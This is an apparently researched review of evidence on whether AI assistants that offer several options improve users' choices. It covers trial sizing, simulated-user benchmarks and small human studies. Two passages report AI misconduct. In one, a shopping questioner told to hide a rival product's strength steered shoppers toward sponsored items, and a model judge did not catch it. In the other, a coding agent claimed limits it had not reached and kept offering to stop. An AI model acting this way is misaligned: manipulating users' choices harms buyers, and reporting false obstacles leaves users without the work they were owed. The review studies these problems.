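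*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In FlatFinder's first round, accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. Detecting a difference that large takes

7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.27² ≈ 48.3,

so 49 people per arm. Telling 80% from 84%, figures from the DiscoverLLM study, takes 1,443. The difference is about a seventh as large, and the number of people needed grows with the square of that ratio.

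| Percentages to tell apart | Source of the figures | People per arm | If 10% drop out | If 32% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 72% | FlatFinder, first round | 49 | 55 | 73 |
| 17% and 28% | Medicare letter, switching | 223 | 248 | 328 |
| 38.2% and 49.5% | Decision aids, average match with values | 299 | 333 | 440 |
| 28% and 36% | Plan advice, switching | 530 | 589 | 780 |
| 80% and 84% | DiscoverLLM | 1,443 | 1,604 | 2,123 |
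| 92.7% and 94.2% | Prenatal screening, match with values | 4,262 | 4,736 | 6,268 |

When the outcome is an average score rather than a percentage, each arm needs 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. If regret scores have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 175 people per arm. Detecting the 1.23-point difference found in the decision-aid trials would take about 4,150 per arm, so felt regret is a poor choice of primary outcome for most laptop studies.

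### Why not to plan for the largest published effect

FlatFinder's 27-point difference came from only 40 students and could be far from the truth, so a study small enough to rely on it could easily miss a real effect. If the real difference were half as large, a study with 49 people per arm would have only about a 27% chance of detecting it. The observed difference would also have to be at least about 20 points to reach significance, so any significant result in favour of suggestions would overstate the real benefit of 13.5 points.

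A safer approach is to size the study to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision about whether to show options. In the earlier cost example, the extra time cost 87.5 cents per person and a better choice was worth $20, so options broke even if they improved the choices of a net 4.4% of people. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 64.4% would take about 1,900 people per arm. A company that would add options only if they raised accuracy by at least 12 points needs 241 per arm.

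The four-arm laptop study would then need 964 people. If the experimenter considers all three comparisons with the Distinct arm equally important, using a stricter threshold of 1.7% for each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5%, but the study then needs about a third more people. The difference between Distinct and Question will probably be smaller than the difference between Distinct and Single, so detecting it would take even more people.

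### Allowing for people who leave or don't look

In the Medicare experiment, 451 people started, 406 answered the first follow-up survey and 305 answered the one a year later. The table uses these loss rates, which are 10% of the starting group by the first survey and 32% by the second. To allow for such losses, the experimenter divides the required number of people by the share expected to remain.

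Decision accuracy needs little allowance for drop-out because people complete the full-list review on the first day, but retest consistency needs more. In the earlier invented example, 60% of the 180 people who returned in one arm and 70% of the 170 who returned in the other chose the same laptop after four weeks. A study of that size has about an even chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. Detecting it more reliably would require 353 people to return in each arm, or 416 per arm at the start if 15% drop out. A larger sample would not correct the bias from uneven drop-out.

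People who stay but ignore the options also make the effect harder to detect. In the plan-advice trial, the tool raised switching by 10 points among those who used it, but by only 8 across everyone assigned to it. Detecting the smaller effect requires 530 people per arm instead of 343. The trial had 384 to 410 people in each arm, so even before drop-out it had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an 8-point effect.

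### What may not carry over to an AI assistant

Experts had checked the options in the medical trials. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, a review of aids for early-stage breast cancer, found that every aid presented the available treatments and that doctors had reviewed almost all of the aids. An assistant chooses and describes options for each user, and nobody checks them first. It may get a laptop's weight wrong, or show three laptops that differ in ways the user doesn't care about. The lack of checking alone could make the benefit smaller than in medicine.

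Patients facing the same decision also saw the same options, and everyone in each insurance trial chose from the same list of plans. A trial of an AI assistant has to test how well the assistant generates options, which requires many different requests. Suppose showing options improves accuracy by 12 points on average, but the benefit varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 241 people per arm spread over only five requests, the chance of detecting the average benefit falls from 80% to about 50%. Having each participant write their own request, as in the four-arm protocol, avoids this problem.

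The drug plans also had a clear measure of success, because a computer could predict what each would cost a given person. But the advice seems to have changed what people wanted. In a statistical model of their choices, people who saw the scores valued an extra star of plan quality at $257 less than people who saw only the information. An assistant that marks one of three laptops as the best match might also change how much a buyer cares about weight, so a study should randomise the label separately from the options.

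People in the comparison arms of these trials got much less help than a user of an AI assistant does. Many patients got only general information, and the Medicare comparison group got a web address. Someone in the Single arm of the laptop study gets a recommendation based on their own request, which may already suit them well. If a pilot shows that 80% of people in that arm choose accurately, showing options can add at most 20 points, less than the 27-point gain seen in FlatFinder, and the experimenter should plan for hundreds or thousands of people per arm.

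## What simulated users can and cannot show

A trial with hundreds of people in each arm is slow and expensive, and training an assistant can take thousands of conversations. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, programs (usually language models) that play the user. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a five-turn simulated conversation at about 19 US cents, while each person in their trial of DiscoverLLM received £3. Simulated users also avoid the carry-over that spoils crossover studies, because a researcher can reset the program between conditions.

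To simulate someone with hidden preferences, a researcher needs:

- a target that the assistant can't see, such as the 1.1-kilogram laptop
- a list of the preferences the user is aware of, which might start with "for work" and "under $1,000"
- a rule for when the assistant's message adds to that list. Showing three laptops with their weights might add "light", while asking "anything else?" adds nothing.

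A language model writes the simulated user's messages from the current list, so the simulated user can't ask for a light laptop until "light" is on the list.

### CoShop's simulated shoppers

Saracay and colleagues built CoShop (June 2026) on their CoPref model, in which a question is enough for users to form preferences about some features, but they need an example or an explanation for others. The benchmark has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each stands in for a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, judging only by the preferences formed so far. The score is the share of shoppers who pick the target.

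The researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it was given each shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help shoppers work out their preferences in conversation. No model passed 56% in the conversational test in any of the three domains. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so current assistants may do better.

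Much of the difficulty came from features that shoppers couldn't answer questions about without examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed that help for some features.

CoShop may exaggerate how often questions fail. The researchers didn't know what the real customers could have put into words, so they sorted features by purchase history. If a customer bought black clothes far more often than their share of the catalogue would suggest, the simulated shopper can state that preference when asked. If the customer bought them about as often as expected, the shopper needs examples, and if less often, an explanation. By this rule, only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers can say what they want to pay when asked, and none of the book shoppers can name a preferred author without an explanation. Most real people could probably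 answer both questions.

### How DiscoverLLM rewards an assistant for discovery

In DiscoverLLM (February 2026), Kim and colleagues used a similar simulated user to train assistants. They started from finished works, such as short stories, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each work's requirements into trees of intents that run from general to specific. One branch might go from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". The user starts with a few general intents, and a more specific intent can emerge only after the one above it.

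This makes the earlier update rule more precise. If *I*(*t*) contains the intents unfolded by turn *t*, and *R*(*t*) those directly below them, then

*I*(*t*+1) = *I*(*t*) ∪ {intents in *R*(*t*) that the reply asks about or satisfies}.

Options that are related to an intent but don't match it also move the simulated user towards stating it. Each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related option contributes 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a rabbit contributes 0.5, which leaves 0.1. If the next reply offers a hamster, the total passes the threshold, and the user can now hint at a cat without naming one. The threshold then returns to 0.6, and further related options can enable the user to name a cat.

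The reward for each reply is the number of newly unfolded intents minus a penalty for length:

reward = (size of *I*(*t*+1) − size of *I*(*t*)) − min(0.001 × tokens above 250, 1).

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces. A 650-token reply that unfolds two intents scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, where 0.4 is the penalty for length. One version of the training allowed 500 tokens before the penalty began.

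The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both of which have successors. They compared the trained versions with the original models, which they tested with and without instructions to help users discover their intents. For Llama, they also compared it with CollabLLM, an earlier model trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. The table gives the share of intents unfolded after five turns, leaving out those that every model or no model unfolded.

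| | Llama, best baseline | Llama, best trained version | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2% | 42.4% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Technical writing | 49.1% | 49.0% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Drawing | 45.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 48.9% |

Training helped in five of the six comparisons, although picking the best of several trained versions afterwards makes the benefit look slightly larger than it is. On creative writing, the trained version of Qwen also used about a third fewer tokens.

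Even in a simulation, unfolding more intents didn't always lead to a better final text. In creative writing, the Llama version that unfolded the most intents satisfied 28.4% of the most specific requirements, while the untrained model satisfied 30.0%.

### Why these simulators can't test whether options reveal preferences

Both designs assume that a matching option reveals a preference and that the preference then persists. A simulated user asks for a light laptop after seeing one because the researchers wrote a rule that makes this happen. Retest consistency would be perfect for the same reason. Every preference in CoShop comes from the target, so it cannot include a user like the desk worker, whose preference came from the display.

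Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real users might need several kinds of help with one feature, or might revise a preference they had settled on. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may start with no direction at all and form their intents entirely in conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they want. They also checked their trial with people to see whether intents stay the same, and found a real reversal in only four of 75 conversations. But those sessions took about 15 minutes, too short to show whether a preference lasts.

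Human evidence contradicts one part of the rule. In both simulators, a message that mentions no particular feature adds nothing to the user's list. Yet the students in the study by Bond and colleagues added objectives after only a warning that people usually miss many. A simulation that leaves this out will overstate the effect of showing options, because it will include preferences that people could have found by thinking a little longer.

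Kim and colleagues also simulated users with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their trained Llama still beat the best baseline, by 4.4 and 2.8 points respectively. But both simulations kept the assumption that matching options reveal preferences, so changing the model that plays the user doesn't test that assumption.

Other benchmarks now use the same assumption. *ACCORD* (2026) includes "triggered" preferences, which simulated shoppers and travellers reveal only after the assistant mentions the relevant feature. One shopper wants a 19-serving pack of protein powder but says so only if the assistant mentions that size. An assistant has to mention such details to score well, whether or not real shoppers would care about them.

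### Comparing strategies and finding failures

Simulated users are more useful for finding faults in an assistant, because anyone can check the transcripts for them. In CoShop, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed shoppers items that didn't exist in 47% of conversations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. A designer can fix these faults before recruiting human participants.

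Simulations also let researchers compare strategies cheaply. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46% when Saracay and colleagues replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones. That makes fuller descriptions worth testing on people, but the simulated shoppers could take in dozens of features at once, whereas real shoppers might stop reading.

### A simulator with choice overload built in

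Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, tried to make simulated users hesitate as people do. Their simulator, Hesitator (May 2026), first checks whether any recommended item is good enough. If one is, it calculates an overload score from four factors, using coefficients from the 2015 review by Chernev and colleagues:

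*d* = 0.41 × set size + 0.55 × complexity + 0.37 × task difficulty + 0.32 × uncertainty about preferences.

Each factor enters as an effect size within the range found in that review. The paper's formula for the chance that the user accepts an item then simplifies to

(1 − sin *d*) ÷ 2.

The chance is 50% when *d* is 0 and about 26% when *d* is 0.5. It is below 1% when every factor is at the top of its range.

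The researchers added this calculation to three existing simulators. In one of them, PersonaLens, purchases of electronics had risen from 60% to 70% as conditions became more demanding, but with the calculation added they fell from 90% to 35%. This fall is not evidence about how people behave, because the formula was written to produce it. Every user in this test saw three products, and only time pressure, the layout and the user's uncertainty changed. A separate test varied the number of products and found that larger sets reduced purchases when users were unsure what they wanted, but the formula builds in that effect too.

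The results without the added calculation are more informative. If ordinary simulated users keep buying no matter how hard the choice becomes, a designer who relies on them may show real people far too much.

### A synthetic test that draws no conclusions about welfare

A shopping assistant might favour a sponsored product just by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed from the start.

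In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, while the other is better on a feature the assistant never mentions. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and two shoppers truthfully answer "comfort". A program that sees only the products and this exchange recommends the sponsored pair to both shoppers. For the shopper who cares most about comfort, the sponsored pair is worth 0.801 and the other 0.530. For the shopper who cares most about the unmentioned feature, the sponsored pair is worth 0.525 and the other 0.760.

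Li ran 40 test cases with questions written by GPT-6 Sol. The model making the recommendation had no information about which product had a sponsor. After a neutral question, it chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The share was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit but also told to stay helpful. When the questioner was told to leave out the rival's main strength, the share rose to 70%, and the average value to the shopper fell by 0.055 (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.083).

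The preferences and the value formula are invented, so Li declines to draw any conclusion about consumer welfare, and the 0.055 isn't a measured loss to any real person. The test does show that an honest answer and a reasonable recommendation can leave a shopper with the worse product. A language model judged 20 of the manipulated cases and rated every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence, although five left the shopper worse off by more than 0.05. A trial with people should therefore judge their choices against a review of the full list, not just against what they told the assistant.

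### Checking a simulator against people

A researcher can give a simulator the first part of a real conversation and compare its next message with what the person wrote. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) did this with conversations between a sales assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Another language model labelled both messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 too high for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly made the simulated buyers too reluctant. Likewise, a simulated laptop shopper may read all three descriptions when a real shopper would have closed the window.

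Another check is whether assistants succeed equally often with real and simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on customer-service tasks at six levels of difficulty. For participants in the United States, success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an average can hide that a simulator represents some groups worse than others.

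*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, which made the assistants look better than they were. The people in the study were acting out assigned goals, so it could not show how anyone discovers a preference.

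Researchers can also test whether training with a simulator produces an assistant that people prefer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had 283 people compare assistants. An assistant trained with a role-playing language model beat the untrained version 51% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real users' messages won 58% of the time. Assistants trained with role-playing models also did badly with other simulators, so testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is a quick first check.

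Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal or telling it to approve faulty work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. A researcher can test the chosen checks by planting similar faults in a simulated laptop shopper, such as making it accept the first laptop shown.

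For a study of options, the rule that adds preferences is the most important thing to check. In the earlier invented results, 30 of 100 people newly mentioned weight after seeing three laptops, and 10 of 100 did so after only being asked again. If everyone needed to see examples before mentioning weight, CoPref would predict 100 and 0. A researcher could replace the fixed rule with probabilities estimated from half of the participants, then test the new rule's predictions on the other half. Contacting participants again after four weeks would show how often the simulated user should forget a preference.

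The last check is whether results from simulated users rank the Single, Question, Similar and Distinct arms in the same order as results from real people. If simulated users do better with distinct options than with a question but real people don't, the simulator is no use for choosing between those two arms, even if its messages sound natural.

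## What studies of language-model assistants have found, and where the evidence is thin

Studies with simulated users can't show whether options help people, and experiments with human users of language-model assistants are still few and mostly small. None of the experiments below compares a single recommendation with several distinct ones and then uses a full-list review, or a similar method, to determine who chose better. In most, participants reported how much they liked the assistant and how pleased they were with what they wrote or picked.

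### Seventy-five people writing with DiscoverLLM

Kim and colleagues tested DiscoverLLM on 75 people, who each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay and had to exchange at least eight messages with a model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a plain model (Qwen3-8B), the same model with a prompt about helping users discover what they want, or the version trained to do so. Participants then rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

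| Model | Rated the interaction 8 or higher | Number of people, if each arm had 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 84% | 21 |
| Plain | 80% | 20 |
| Prompted | 72% | 18 |

Kim and colleagues don't give the size of each arm, but the percentages fit 25 people in each. If so, the trained model's 4-point lead over the plain one amounts to one person. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to 25 points, so the trained model could be much better or clearly worse. Participants also rated their finished writing higher with the trained model, but nobody else judged the writing, and nobody asked them beforehand what they wanted from it.

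Comparing the prompted model with the plain one is more useful to a designer considering adding options to an existing assistant, because only the prompt differs. In simulated conversations, the plain model nearly always wrote one draft and kept revising it, while the prompted model more often offered several possibilities or asked questions. With real people, the prompted model got slightly fewer high ratings (18 against 20), but the difference is too small to mean anything. The comments are more informative. People said the prompted model's options gave them ideas of their own, but also that it wasted time before starting to write.

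Kim and colleagues report that people using the trained model took no longer than the others, and their times varied less. The eight-message minimum limited how much time any version could save. Some people found the trained model's options "overwhelming" and "a bit standardised", which suggests that there were too many options, that they were too alike, or both.

In one of the four conversations with a reversal, the person went from fantasy to something "grounded in reality", and in another, the person went from free verse to rhyme. A language model first flagged likely reversals and the researchers checked only those, so four is a minimum. They also didn't count people who asked for one suggested direction and then another. Excluding those people makes sense if they were just browsing, but some might have been discovering what they wanted.

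### Choosing among AI characters that disagree

*ChoiceMates* is closer to the laptop example. Its tool helps people choose a product they know little about by letting them talk to several AI characters. Each character recommends one product and explains the priorities behind that choice. For example, a professional photographer character recommends a particular camera for its image quality. The user can question one character, ask several to debate, or add more.

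One study compared ChoiceMates with the open web, including YouTube and ChatGPT, and with a custom version of ChatGPT that creates its own agents and leads the user through the decision. Twelve people aged 18 to 35 each looked for climbing shoes, a fabric shaver and a robot vacuum cleaner, using a different tool for each product and spending up to 20 minutes on each search. The researchers varied which tool came first and which product was paired with each tool.

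| | Web | Custom ChatGPT | ChoiceMates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood their own situation (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 5.58 | 6.25 |
| Quality of the final decision (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Options and criteria saved | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

ChoiceMates scored significantly higher than the web on understanding and satisfaction, and significantly higher than the custom ChatGPT on decision quality. The number of saved items, the study's closest measure to a preference count, did not differ significantly.

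One participant came to care about portability because a character kept bringing it up, and then asked about it for every product. The participant may have made the kind of discovery that designers hope for, or the repetition may have created the preference. The study provided no way to tell which.

The quality scores are participants' own ratings, made right after they chose. Participants only had to name a "strong option", which didn't have to be their final choice, and nobody bought anything. One participant said that with the custom ChatGPT they ended up with a product they were unlikely to buy. The researchers left out an ordinary single assistant to avoid tiring people with a fourth task, so the study can't show whether several characters are better than one. The study took place between late 2023 and early 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and current assistants would be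 a much stronger comparison.

### Options that appear in a stale feed

In Xie and Qi's experiment, 28 people browsed a feed in which about 80% of posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. For 14 of them, the AI described what dominated the feed, offered three or four directions to click on, asked one follow-up question, and gradually mixed in new posts. The other 14 had a chat box that asked how it could help and waited for a reply.

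| In 15 minutes of browsing | AI started | User started |
|---|---|---|
| Categories browsed, out of 14 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Time until the first post from a neglected category | 89 seconds | 247 seconds |
| Characters typed (median) | 0 | 73 |
| Perceived effort (1 to 7) | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Everyone also used the plain feed and a search box. People who had to start the chat themselves browsed no more categories than people did with search.

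These are big differences for such a small study, but the increase in categories browsed was partly built into the AI-led version. When someone clicked "show me more travel", travel posts replaced some of the food posts. People did look at the new posts for twice as long as the old ones (4.8 seconds against 2.3), which may show interest or just novelty. The researchers had also made the feeds repetitive for the study, so they didn't test people who were bored with their own feeds, and they didn't check whether people still wanted travel posts the next day.

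The most useful finding is that seven of the 14 people with the empty chat box didn't open it in the first five minutes. Four of them said later that they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon, so offering alternatives only on request would have missed all seven.

But the AI-led version differed from the other in four ways: it started the conversation, described the feed, offered options and asked a follow-up question. To isolate the effect of the options, researchers could give another group the same opening description followed by an open question, such as "What would you like more of?" If the people shown options still did better, the difference would be due to the options.

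### Questions that contain two options

Zheng and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on clarifying questions, with 90 people in each arm. It is also relevant to showing alternatives, because each question offered two, with an advantage and a drawback for each. One question asked whether the person would rather install a smart lock themselves or have someone do it. In effect, the experiment compared answering directly with answering after the user had chosen between alternatives for two parts of the decision.

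As described earlier, people who got the questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking, and accepted more faulty answers. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the answer that a question had covered than in a part that no question had covered. For example, someone who had just said they wanted a professional to install the lock might see that the answer included one and overlook that the appointment was too late. People's general trust in the assistant did not change, so an experimenter who measured only trust would not have detected these effects.

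The same thing could happen with laptops. A user who picks "light" from three alternatives may check the recommended laptop's weight and miss that it costs $1,080. An experimenter can test for this by making some answers break one of the user's requirements. Planting factual errors would probably be less informative, because few people notice them. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

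The experiment doesn't show whether people made better choices overall. In ordinary use, the questions would also improve many answers by tailoring them to the user, and that benefit could outweigh the extra mistakes. Zheng and colleagues planted a fault in two of every three answers, presumably a far higher rate than a good assistant would produce.

### Several answers to one question

Earlier studies examined what people do when a language model contradicts itself. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) had 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers made the passages by editing text that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023.

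People who read conflicting passages perceived the AI as less capable. Their comprehension scores were about the same as other people's, but were slightly higher (0.13 standard deviations) after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. In separate analyses, the gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

Participants also answered the question before reading. The table shows how many switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer when three passages conflicted.

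| | All passages agreed | Passages conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Person was wrong at first, AI was right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Person was right at first, AI was wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

In Lee and colleagues' study, conflicting answers made people less willing to follow the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People became more cautious but not visibly better at telling good advice from bad, so the figures support a weaker claim than the paper's suggestion that conflict encourages people to examine answers critically. The groups were small, though, and everyone answered the same question.

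This experiment, like the earlier ones with ten answers and with several advisers, used a question with a correct answer, so its results may not hold for choosing a laptop, where the best option depends on the person.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) assumed in *LLMartini* that people want several answers, and studied how to make comparing them easier. In their survey of 383 people, 93% said they used more than one model. Their tool puts answers from several models on one page, merges what the answers share, and colours the differences. Eighteen people each did 12 tasks with the tool and 12 by switching between browser tabs.

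The tool cut the average time per task from 3.40 to 2.59 minutes, not counting the time people spent thinking up a request or waiting for the models. Perceived workload, measured by the NASA Task Load Index, fell from 60 to 41. A task ended when the person had a combined answer they found acceptable, so Shi and colleagues have no independent measure of the answers' quality. Both versions showed several answers, so the result supports laying out alternatives carefully but doesn't show that people needed them.

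### What records of real conversations can show

All these people were taking part in a study, whereas *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) looked at what real buyers had already said to assistants. From 317 stored conversations, Tannenbaum kept 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, mostly a hotel or other travel. In 52 of these (78%), the assistant gave options, named places to buy, or preferred one option under certain conditions.

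Only 18 users wrote again about the same purchase, and none said that they had bought something or given up. As Tannenbaum points out, the records are consistent with all 67 people buying something and with none of them doing so.

The 78% isn't a reliable estimate of how often assistants offer options either. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from a collection that a company had selected for business research. Tannenbaum founded the company, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. A single AI assistant labelled the conversations, and no independent human checked the labels.

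Surveys can cover users' actual decisions, but their figures are easy to misread, because a chatbot that has very little influence in each conversation can still influence most users at some point. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults in which about 57.5% of AI users said they had at some point bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they had at some point decided against a purchase because of one. If each conversation had a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, about 58% of people would have bought something after 17 conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58).

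Researchers can learn more by linking conversations to what people do next. *Straight to the Product* (2026) matches assistants' answers to users' later visits to online shops. People tended to view the products named in their own answer rather than those named in someone else's, and visits rose far more for products the assistant recommended than for those it only mentioned. Comparing each answer with other people's helps account for products that are popular with everyone. But someone who asks about light laptops was already more likely to look at them, so the pattern doesn't prove that the answer led to the visit.

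Even complete records of conversations and purchases would not be enough to show whether options affect what people buy or return. People who get three options have probably asked a vaguer question than people who get one, and may be further from buying. If they buy less often, or return more of what they buy, those differences may be the whole reason. A company that runs an assistant could solve this problem by randomly choosing which requests or users get options, as the Alibaba experiment did with product messages.

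### Coding agents offer choices all the time

The best usage data on option prompts come from software, though shopping gets most of the attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped working on its own, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

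Claude sorted the turns into these categories. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, so the percentages may have changed. They show that coding agents already routinely offer users options, but not whether having the choice led to better software or whether users would have been just as happy if the agent had chosen for them. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

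The options an agent offers may also steer the user towards finishing early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person worked with coding agents to make low-level code run faster. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop. The person kept refusing, and every large improvement came after they asked about a different part of the problem or rejected a limit the agent claimed to have reached. A less stubborn user might have accepted one of the 24 offers and never learned what they had missed. This is a single project with no comparison, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

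Most tests of how well coding agents clarify requests involve no human users. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 pieces of software to build from incomplete requirements, with another language model playing the client. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for identifying the questions whose answers would change what the program does, and a plugin that shows developers the unresolved choices and their alternatives. It leaves the effect on developers' effort and code quality to future work.

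A trial with people would not be hard to design. The experimenter randomly assigns each developer to one of two versions of the agent. When the agent is about to offer a choice between approaches, one version offers it and the other goes ahead with the approach it ranks first. The experimenter then records the total time the task takes, how much of the code the developer has replaced a month later, and whether the developer would have chosen differently after seeing all the approaches. Keeping each developer on one version throughout is safer than randomizing each choice, because developers may learn from the choices they see.

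### The studies side by side

The table covers the experiments above, plus the small sweater study by Saracay and colleagues.

| Study | People | Compared with | Preferences recorded first | Standard of quality | Follow-up | Cost measured | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (DiscoverLLM) | 75 | Plain model, prompted model | No | Own rating | None | Time | No |
| *ChoiceMates* | 12 | Web, custom ChatGPT | No | Own rating | None | Searches, task load | No |
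| Xie and Qi | 28 | Empty chat box, search, plain feed | No | None | None | Time, typing, effort | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 | Direct answer | Researchers set the requirements | Broken requirements | None | Review time | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 252 | One passage | First answer to a factual question | Comprehension test | None | None | No |
| Shi and colleagues | 18 | Switching tabs | No | Own acceptance | None | Time, task load | No |
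| Saracay and colleagues | 25 | Nothing | Yes, feature by feature | None | None | None | No |

Only the two largest studies used a standard of quality that didn't depend on participants' own opinions, and in both, the researchers decided what counted as right. Where participants' own preferences mattered, researchers checked the results only against ratings. In four of the seven studies, the researchers had built the tools they were testing. In two of those, ChoiceMates and LLMartini, all participants used both the new tool and a familiar alternative, so they could easily guess which one the researchers hoped they would like.

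The sweater study is the only one that recorded what people wanted before they saw examples, and it had no comparison arm. Preferences are also hard to record well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but predicted little about which concrete features, such as length, they rewarded. A laptop study that asks only whether "portability" matters may likewise fail to predict who will pay for a lighter machine, so it should also ask about weight limits and prices.

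No study in the table contacted people again. The closest is a second study in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, in which Kim and colleagues followed three people who used an interface with built-in questions and alternatives six or seven times over three to four days. Several of the participants' preferences about how the interface should ask things settled quickly. But each person's earlier behaviour predicted whether they would act on the next prompt only slightly better than everyone's pooled behaviour did. The two larger trials of AI advice described earlier followed people for longer, but didn't vary whether the assistant showed alternatives.

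The last column is "No" throughout because nobody's choice decided what they received or were paid. Zheng and colleagues paid a £0.20 bonus to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, regardless of what they chose. Ellis and Huang did attach real money to choices between lotteries, and found that as few as two choices gave an AI as much information about a person as that person's written instructions did. People also often picked the less accurate way of informing the AI. The experiment is good evidence that choices reveal preferences, but it tested how well the AI could predict people, not whether seeing options helped them choose. The evidence on real purchases all comes from records without random assignment.

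### Which steps have been tested

The evidence gets weaker along the five steps from seeing options to being better off.

| Step | With people who use language-model assistants | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees the options | Partly. Unasked options reached all 14 people in one study, while half the people with an empty chat box hadn't opened it after five minutes | Assumed |
| A new preference appears | Partly. People report it and say more after seeing examples, but no study compared this with a well-worded second request | Built into the rules |
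| The choice changes | For factual answers only | Yes, by design |
| The result is better | By people's own ratings only | Yes, against a target the researchers chose |
| The gain exceeds the cost | Not tested | Only as a penalty for long replies |

Nobody has tested with human participants whether the preferences a language-model assistant elicits still guide their choices weeks later, or whether showing them different options would have elicited different preferences.

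Modest changes to existing experiments could fill the biggest gap. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, people choose an eBook from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an AI shopping assistant. An experimenter could use the same set-up but have one assistant recommend a single book and another show three distinct ones, then let everyone review a fixed list of 40 books before deciding whether to switch. Books are cheap enough that the experimenter could give every participant their final choice, then ask a month later whether they finished it.

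### Who and what the studies leave out

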